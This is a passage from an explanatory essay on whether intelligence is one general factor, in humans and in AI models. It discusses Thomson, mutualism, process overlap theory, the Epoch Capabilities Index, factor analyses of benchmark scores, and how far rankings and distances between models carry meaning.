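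Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, uses this equivalence to argue against Thomson. An element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only replaced one large *g* with "a gaggle of little gs". Thomson's model also doesn't explain how a mind would divide a problem among its elements and combine the partial answers. Adding more elements would not necessarily help, because the steps of a complex problem usually depend on one another.

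Tredoux is right that the elements in the random version are fairly general, since a typical one is used in six of the ten tests. But if a tutor could strengthen one element, a pupil would do slightly better on about six of the tests and no better on the others, whereas in the common-cause model, strengthening the cause would raise all ten scores.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected to Thomson's account on empirical grounds. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although on Thomson's account they should use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although they seem to overlap a lot, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that these findings are robust. They consider some overlap inevitable, because nobody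 seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Another possibility is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child grows up. For example, a child with a better memory can learn more sophisticated strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call this mutualism and compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with cleaner water may also have more kinds of fish and more varied plants, but biologists would not need a general lake factor to explain this, because the parts of a lake affect one another.

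Their model borrows an equation from ecology:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*, summed over every other ability *j*.

- *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, and the left-hand side is how fast it is growing.
- *aᵢ* controls the speed of growth.
- *Kᵢ* is the limit that the ability would reach on its own.
- *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

Each ability *xᵢ* stops growing when it equals *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, which is its own limit *Kᵢ* plus a small contribution from every other ability.

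Van der Maas and colleagues simulated people with 16 abilities, an average limit of 3 and a value of 0.05 for every *M*. A person with average limits ends up at 12 on every ability, since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If that person's limit for memory were 1 point higher, memory would end up 1.14 points higher and each of the other abilities 0.19 points higher. In a simulated population of 1,000, the limits varied independently of one another. Mutual help raised the correlations between abilities from close to zero to about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the resulting correlations well.

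In this model, two people can have the same high overall score for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language. The model also fits the finding that tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, since in early childhood the abilities have not yet had time to affect one another.

Critics of mutualism have pointed out that training one skill often does little for others. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the model only requires abilities to help one another weakly, and even allows a few to hinder one another. Another critic, Gilles Gignac, argued that *g* is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism implies that correlations should grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan answered that Gignac's main premise was wrong.

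### Overlapping executive processes

Kovacs and Conway agree with Thomson that tests overlap, but they are much more specific about what the tests share. Most tests require people to keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and keep track of what they have done so far. Psychologists call these executive processes. A vocabulary test also requires verbal processes, and a test of mentally rotating shapes requires spatial ones, but people can fail either by losing track of the task.

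In Thomson's model a strong element can make up for a weak one, because a score is a sum. Kovacs and Conway instead multiply the chances of success in each domain:

P(correct answer) = P(executive success) × P(verbal success), for a question that needs both.

Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of meeting a question's executive demands and Ben has a 40% chance. If each person's chance of meeting its verbal demands rises from 50% to 90%, Anna's chance of answering correctly rises from 45% to 81%, but Ben's rises only from 20% to 36%. The verbal improvement helps Ben less than half as much because poor concentration often spoils his answer anyway.

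This would explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with lower scores, as Kovacs and Conway report. People like Ben fail many kinds of question for the same reason, whereas people like Anna mostly fail because of a particular weakness. It would also explain why a person's slowest reactions, which may reflect lapses of attention, predict *g* better than their fastest. In one study, the correlation was nearly twice as large for the slowest reactions. Thomas Coyle found no such difference among people in the top 1%.

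Working memory tests, such as remembering the last word of each sentence while reading the sentences aloud, correlate with *g* as highly as 0.8, while very simple mental tasks rarely correlate with it above 0.3. This fits the theory well, because working memory tests make heavy executive demands. But it is not decisive, because *g* could still have a common cause that working memory tests simply measure well.

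At least one defender of *g* welcomes process overlap theory as an addition to *g* theory rather than a rival (*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies*, 2016). A few processes that enter most tests do come close to the "group of Functions" that Spearman allowed for. But Kovacs and Conway still reject a single general ability, because there are several largely independent executive processes and none of them has to enter every test.

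### Evidence beyond the correlations

Researchers can use brain injuries to test whether people rely on one general ability for everything. Damage to one area can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while damage to another does the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if spatial and verbal tests relied on the same ability. A defender of *g* can answer that the injury affected a specific ability lower in the hierarchy and left *g* alone. That is possible, but *g* would then explain less of how people perform on the tests. The injuries are also hard to explain with Thomson's theory, as Jensen and Eysenck noted, since damage to elements that many tests share should lower scores on many tests.

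Where the damage occurs also matters. In a study of brain-injured patients, an amount of damage that predicted a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ in certain frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 1 point elsewhere. Damage to each of these regions contributed separately to the loss. This suggests that some parts of the brain matter for many kinds of reasoning, as executive processes would, but do not form a single mechanism.

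Scores have also risen unevenly over time. On some tests of fluid reasoning, each generation scored as much as 15 IQ points higher than the one before, but scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If a common cause had improved, scores should have risen on all the tests that depend on it. Some defenders of *g* reply that the gains were not in *g*, and researchers still dispute this.

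The best evidence for mutualism comes from testing the same people more than once. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, including 566 tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a *g* model or a model in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. This is what one would expect if the two abilities help each other, but the study was observational, so something else could have driven both gains.

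A newer result is more doubtful. Ren and colleagues tested 160 schoolchildren in China three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning (the ability to connect pieces of information) strengthen each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a 2026 comment, uses simulated reanalyses to dispute that conclusion.

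Genetic studies can also find a general factor by looking for genetic differences that affect several abilities at once. A 2025 analysis, *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*, compared such a factor with 20 other traits and found significant links to 15 of them. But for five traits, including educational attainment, lifespan and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), some of the link seemed to involve more specific abilities. Shared genes do not settle which explanation is right, because under mutualism a gene that improved only memory would eventually raise every other ability a little.

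The evidence is strongest against a single general ability that people use in every test. It does not rule out a common influence, such as the condition of the brain's white matter, that makes many separate processes work better or worse. The other explanations are compatible with one another, since different tests could use some of the same executive processes while abilities also help each other grow. Van der Maas and colleagues have proposed a model that combines these ideas.

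### Differences between people and mechanisms inside them

Psychologists could know exactly how people differ without knowing how any one person thinks. If John has a large vocabulary, he is also likely to be good at rotating shapes in his head, but Kovacs and Conway point out that this does not mean he uses the same ability for both. They also imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still reason and remember but would have no *g*, because *g* describes differences between people and nobody else would be left.

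A process can be essential to a test without contributing to *g* if people barely differ in it. For example, if a puzzle requires people to tell red, green and yellow shapes apart, colour vision will have almost no effect on the differences in their scores unless some of them are partly colour-blind.

Change within one person can also follow a different pattern from differences between people. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a 2026 study of children's intellectual development, found that *g* was a robust summary of the abilities children had attained but did not by itself shape how each child changed. Attention and executive control did not drive change at every stage either, and at some stages the main limits were higher-order reasoning and the ability to connect several relations at once. If this is right, both mutualism and process overlap theory need to allow for connections that change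 with age.

### Is *g* a real thing?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that believers in *g* were guilty of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. The charge fits anyone who extracts a factor from a table of correlations and concludes that it is a mechanism in the brain, because Thomson's elements produce an equally large factor without any such mechanism.

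Denny Borsboom and colleagues made the distinction between a common cause and an index more precise in 2003. As Kovacs and Conway explain, someone who says that *g* causes test scores has to believe that *g* exists whether or not anyone measures it. Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as an index, but they accept that more specific abilities, such as verbal ability, do cause test scores.

Defenders of *g* need not claim that it is one mechanism. Jensen denied that it was a mental process, and wrote that an observer could discover a process by studying one person, but had to compare several people to discover a factor. On this view, *g* might reflect some property, such as speed, that affects many separate processes. Tredoux adds that Thomson's supporters cannot consistently object to reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing, since they believe in many hidden elements instead of one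 hidden factor.

Neither Gould's charge nor the two replies settle whether *g* has a single cause. Thomson warned readers in 1916 not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because the mathematics left the question open. Something can also be real in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives, as GDP is. By 1950 Thomson was willing to say in a book that *g* might come to have "a very real existence" in this sense, though the next edition left this out.

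## Do AI systems' test scores show one general capability or several?

Like people, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the correlation is often stronger than it is in people. Researchers study this by comparing models' scores across benchmarks, much as they would compare pupils' marks across school subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or a list of bugs to fix in real software.

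The results are harder to interpret than Spearman's because AI companies build each model to beat earlier ones, often with well-known benchmarks in mind. The models in a typical study also span several years of fast progress, so some are bad at nearly everything and others are good at nearly everything.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is meant to solve a practical problem. A benchmark that can separate this year's best models gives almost every model from a few years ago a score near zero, and a benchmark that could separate the old models is now so easy that the new ones all score near 100%. Few models have taken the same set of tests. Epoch AI therefore fits one equation to all the scores at once:

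score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

- The score is the share of the benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1.
- *C* is the model's capability. Each model has only one value of *C*, which applies to every benchmark.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as *C*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope. If it is high, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the problems to solving most of them.
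- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, σ(−2) is 0.12, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is 0.73.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on it while another scores 12%. The stronger model's capability is then 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker model's is 2 units below, so they are 3 units apart. If the slope were 3, the same scores would put them 1 unit apart. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests they took.

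The predicted score depends only on the product *α*(*C* − *D*). Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI fits all the values together, so new results for one model can slightly change another model's ECI. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166.

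The equation cannot represent two models that each do better on different benchmarks, except as noise. The slopes are positive and the S-curve always rises, so the model with the higher *C* has the higher predicted score on every benchmark. Epoch AI says the assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities is over-simplified.

Evidence for a general capability therefore has to come from how well one number per model fits the scores, not from the existence of an ECI score. The fitting procedure would give every model a value of *C* even if its results followed no consistent pattern, and a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

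### How closely the scores rise together

A single number summarizes a model's test scores surprisingly well. Epoch AI ranked models on each of more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The correlation across categories is about the same as the one between French and mathematics in Spearman's class.

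Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also calculates the principal components of the scores. The first component explains about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight, including 0.30 for graduate-level science questions and 0.29 for a programming test. Many models had not taken all the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases. This may have made the table look more orderly than complete results would.

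Two studies that used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis found an even larger share:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component carried 79% of the variance. The table had 96 rows, but some models appeared more than once because Zhu counted each setting for how hard a model thinks as a separate entry.

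Both studies found one factor worth keeping, using a method called parallel analysis. Researchers generate random tables of the same size as the real one, and keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor from nearly all the random tables. The two studies are not fully independent because they used the same tester's results, but both match Epoch AI's finding that a single dimension dominates. In human testing, the first component usually explains only 40–60% of the variance.

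Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 language models' results on 27 tasks, and called them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in 591 models' results on 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. In 2026, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks.

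Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues kept any factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does, a rule that usually finds several factors even in random data. Zhu points out that the count depends on the rule as much as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested, since researchers in 2023 and 2026 were testing very different systems.

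### Evidence of further dimensions

Epoch AI found a second component that was barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

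The second component must have both positive and negative weights, because it is constructed to be unrelated to the first, whose weights are all positive. The grouping of models by company is more informative. It is consistent with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs with little supervision. If work on coding automatically produced equal gains in everything else, we would not expect a company's priorities to show up in its models' scores.

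*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, groups models by release date and analyses each period separately. Its four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
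| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer takes it as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but cautions that the samples are too small to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The newest models also scored close to the maximum on some tests. When all models score that high, the remaining differences between them are largely due to luck and so don't correlate across tests.

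When Krakauer instead added the models to a single pool in order of release, the first component stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%. The two analyses are compatible because a pool that runs from 2022 to 2025 contains huge differences in overall ability, which outweigh the differences in profile. Similarly, age predicts reading ability very well across a primary school but hardly at all within one class, where the children are nearly the same age. The pooled figure is useful for comparing models from different years, but choosing between this month's best models requires the figure for models of about the same age, which is lower and much less certain.

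Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But an average close to this is nearly guaranteed, because the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally. What remains of each model's scores must therefore add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

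In a different test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a single general factor or three factors. Three factors predicted better, both for the benchmarks that imitate paid work and for the rest. For the paid-work benchmarks, they explained an additional 4% or so of the variance in scores. Three factors did better with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but the single factor did better with methods based on decision trees. So a table of scores can pass the usual test for a single factor and still contain other information that improves prediction, although the improvement here was small.

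These analyses can also find only the dimensions on which the chosen benchmarks differ. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, which involve completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens and working out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on an image version of the pattern test correlated with those averages at only 0.09. People scored 81% on the image version and about 44% on the text version, whereas models generally did better on text. The correlations are rough because there were so few models, but one would expect some tests outside the usual benchmarks to measure little of the general factor, as the image version appears to.

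Adding human scores to the table makes a single dimension much harder to defend. Most people solve nearly all of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do about as well as chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No values of *C* can reproduce both orders, because the ECI equation gives the test-taker with the higher *C* a higher predicted score on every benchmark.

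In September 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI published an extension of the index with four abilities instead of one. It replaces *α*(*C* − *D*) with

*a₁C₁* + *a₂C₂* + *a₃C₃* + *a₄C₄* − *D*,

where each *C* is one of a test-taker's abilities and each *a* is how much a benchmark depends on it. The test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging from average humans to committees of experts. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (mainly visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) and legacy question answering (older tests that are now easy). The best models were above every human group on the scientific axis, but human experts were still ahead of every model on fluid intelligence.

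These axes depend partly on two assumptions that the researchers added, because only 6% of the table had scores in it and repeated runs on the data alone produced different axes. The first assumption was that some human groups are at least as good as others on every ability, so a domain expert could not fall below a skilled generalist. The second was that each new release in a family of models was expected to improve on the one before unless its scores suggested otherwise. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently from the other six. The best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence in those four runs, but had probably passed the average person in the other six.

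The four-axis version predicted scores the researchers had left out much better than a single axis did. But the evidence that describing people and models takes more than one axis is stronger than the evidence for these four. The reversal between puzzles and science questions is visible in the raw scores, whereas the names and positions of the axes depend on a table with many missing scores and on assumptions about who should be better than whom.

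### One factor without one ability

Thomson's dice produced a large first factor without any common cause, and AI models offer several further ways to get one.

Model size is the most obvious reason that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and models with more of them tend to do better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large public table of results mostly reflected model size. According to Zhu, the factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from a model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

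Model size would be a common cause of the scores, but it need not work through a general ability. A larger library is more useful to both historians and chemists because it has room for more books on each subject. Size also didn't explain all of the correlation between scores, since a correlation of 0.48 remained after Kearns adjusted for it. Developers keep the size of most leading models secret, so nobody can repeat this adjustment on the newest ones.

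Release date can stand in for a model's size. In a primary school, pupils with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Newer models likewise have several advantages, including more computing power, more data and better training methods. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. Zhu had decided beforehand that only a fall of at least 15 points would confirm the prediction, and so reported that the prediction had failed.

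Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that score above the trend for their release date on one benchmark usually do so on the others too. But this adjustment removes only a steady trend over time. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will probably score higher on all five benchmarks.

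Newer models are better, and Zhu notes that the part of the scores that follows the release date includes real progress. Adjusting for the date removes that progress along with the rest of the date-related differences. The adjusted scores measure how much models of the same age still differ along one dimension, but they don't explain why newer models improved.

Shared training data could produce a common factor even if no skill helped any other. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer points out. If a developer doubles the size of the collection, it will probably contain more law, chemistry and computer code, and the model may improve at each subject only because it has more material on that subject. Similarly, richer households tend to have better cars and better cookers, but buying a better cooker doesn't improve the car.

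The same would happen if developers deliberately trained their models on many subjects at once. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations. Researchers could try to distinguish them by giving models a truly unusual test and checking whether the scores follow the general factor, but outsiders seldom know what a model has seen in training, so they would find it hard to judge which tests are unusual.

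The choice of benchmarks also affects the factor. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible, but they favour tasks on which developers are already trying to improve their models. A benchmark on which all models do equally badly adds nothing to the correlations, even if it tests something important. People who design IQ tests make similar choices, for example by avoiding questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

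None of these explanations rules out a general ability. A larger model could reason better about everything, or it could have learned many subjects independently, and the correlations alone can't distinguish the two. The factor's larger size in machines than in people doesn't help, because a wide range of model sizes and release dates would enlarge it in either case.

### Rankings and distances

Even if a single dimension is good enough for some purpose, the index may show only which of two models is ahead, not how far apart they are. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the index can support rankings but not claims about how large the gaps between models are.

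The argument depends on the S-curve. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic function puts them at 0, 1 and 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so progress looks steady. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first step would be 23 points and the second 15, so progress would seem to be slowing. Both methods rank the models in the same order. Lewis reports that Epoch AI's researchers compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and that the two fitted the real data almost equally well, each accounting for 86% to 87% of the variation.

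Replacing every capability *C* with *f*(*C*), where *f* is any strictly increasing function, keeps the models in the same order. If model Q is between P and R, the gap from P to R also stays larger than the gap from P to Q. But *f* can change whether the step from P to Q is larger than the step from Q to R, and people need that comparison to judge whether AI progress is speeding up.

Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes fairly little difference to the broad picture. The larger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. If progress were slowing but each new benchmark could detect smaller differences than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would keep rising quickly, and the index might show a straight line. The fitting procedure can correct for this by giving the newer benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape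 once shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not how far apart they are.

The ECI seems to have risen faster since about the middle of 2024, shortly before reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and suggests that some of the acceleration may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis also says the evidence is far from conclusive, because the slopes might have risen for other reasons while the index measured progress correctly.

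A second popular measure is a model's time horizon, which the research organisation METR estimates. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that the model completes half the time. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress can look linear on the ECI but exponential when measured by time horizon.

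Treating a model's time horizon as a direct measure of its capability leads to strange conclusions. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Someone might accept that conclusion about the commercial value of doing longer tasks, but few people would accept it about intelligence.

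One possible fix is to build a set of benchmarks that all have the same slope. A gain of one unit would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark, so the distances would have a definite meaning. But as Lewis points out, they would measure differences in the odds of answering test questions correctly. Someone whose odds on a mathematics test are twice another person's is not necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

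Lewis thinks researchers may eventually develop better scales, as physicists did for temperature. Early thermometers containing different liquids disagreed because the liquids expanded slightly differently, and physicists only gradually worked out what thermometers should measure. Nobody has an equivalent theory of capability yet. For now, an ECI of 166 is good evidence that a model is generally more capable than one at 130, but the 36-unit difference has little meaning outside the index.

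### Prediction beyond the tests

A useful index should also predict performance on tasks that were not used to calculate it. Differences between subjects can make that prediction wrong even when the overall scores are close. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Epoch AI also calculates scores for particular fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A software company that relied on the general index would have chosen the model with the lower software engineering score.

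Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%, as one would expect from models with similar ECI scores.

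The next versions no longer scored the same, although they roughly tie at the top of the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

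A 17-point gap is large for two models with nearly the same index score, but it comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation. If the second round had 11 equally weighted tasks like the first, one model succeeding completely and the other failing completely on two of them could produce an 18-point gap. The index could still be useful for predicting real work, because both models were at the top of it, and comparing only the best models removes most of the differences that an index is good at detecting. Age is similarly a poor predictor of reading ability within a single school class. A fairer test of the index would check whether much weaker models also did worse work.

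The same two models ranked in the opposite order on another set of realistic tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. An employer could reasonably trust either ranking, depending on whether the work was more like Epoch AI's tasks or those in GDPx.

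## Is the potential to learn new tasks a single ability?

Tests like these measure what a model can currently do. Someone who believes in general intelligence can accept that the results are uneven and reply that a mind is general if it can learn many new things, regardless of its current skills.

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement illustrates this with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but she will struggle to find her way somewhere new. Beth can work out a route to anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even plan the streets of another town.

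An examiner who tested Alice and Beth only on the way to the hardware store might rate Alice higher, so present skill can be a poor guide to potential. But Beth's advantage is limited to tasks that depend on the layout of streets, and we have no reason to expect her to learn the violin faster than Alice. The example shows that some ways of learning are much broader than others, but not that one ability lies behind all learning.

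### Learning and competence

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for doing good work. The two abilities usually go together in humans, but someone can be competent without being able to learn. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent.

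AI developers routinely separate the ability to learn from the skills already learned. They train a system, then release a fixed version that can work without learning anything more. They can also train a better version on the pooled experience of many copies, then update every copy to it. The separation is less clean in language models, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, but the released model itself stays the same.

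This distinction resolves a disagreement about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Epoch AI treats it as a narrow system because it could only play Go. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement treats it as a step towards generality because a variant of its algorithm also broke records at chess and excelled at Atari games. Both are right, since Epoch AI is describing the trained program and the supplement is describing the method that produced it.

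Drexler also points out that the ability to learn is itself a capability. A system that writes a translation program has developed a new capability without changing itself. General intelligence could then be a service that many specialised systems provide together, with some proposing designs and others building or testing them. The potential to learn new tasks would belong to the whole group, much as a city can build a hospital although no resident could build one alone.

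But if learning is one more thing a system can do, the critics' question also applies to learning. People can be good at some skills and bad at others, and their ability to learn might also vary depending on what they are learning.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, comes with a formula. In simplified form, it is

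intelligence = the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of *w* × *d*/(*p* + *e*).

- *w* is how much the task counts.
- *d* is how difficult it is to generalise, meaning how far the task goes beyond what the training covered.
- *p* is the relevant prior knowledge that the system had at the start.
- *e* is the relevant experience it received during training.

The full version also averages over different courses of training that could bring the system to the required level of skill.

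Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and play it equally well after an hour. For both, the difficulty *d* is 0.6 and the experience *e* is 0.2. The first has hardly played cards before, so *p* is 0.1 and the fraction is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second has played bridge for years, so *p* is 0.4 and the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The bridge player gets half the credit for the same result because the game was less new to her.

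The formula deals well with the case of Maria, who speaks four languages because she grew up with them. It also explains why Chollet is unimpressed when a developer gets a high score by training on a huge number of similar problems, since the training raises *e* along with the skill.

It does not make potential a single ability, though. The result is an average over tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, as with Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet makes this explicit by defining intelligence relative to a particular range of tasks. The exact versions of *d*, *p* and *e* also depend on the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, which nobody can calculate in general.

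### Can one learner be better at learning everything?

No learner does better than any other on average over all possible problems. The claim that potential is a single ability therefore has to be about the problems that actually come up, and it could still be false for those. For example, an adult usually learns tax law more easily than a child does but has more trouble learning a new accent.

If minds have to trade flexible exploration against long-term planning, as Gopnik suggests, then which mind has the greater potential to learn new tasks depends on what those tasks are.

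Something similar can happen when developers train a language model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a problem and gets a reward if its answer is right. Training made the model more reliable but less varied. On a 2024 mathematics competition, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90% of them at least once, and the trained model solved only 83%.

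The difference on the last measure is only two problems out of 30, and on the 2025 competition the trained model instead solved two more. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training improved both measures, from 4% to 10% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. So reliability and variety can conflict but don't always.

A more direct test of whether potential is a single quantity is to give many models the same training and see whether the same ones always come out ahead. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They first tested every model as it was. Then they trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 practice examples, and tested all 1,464 copies.

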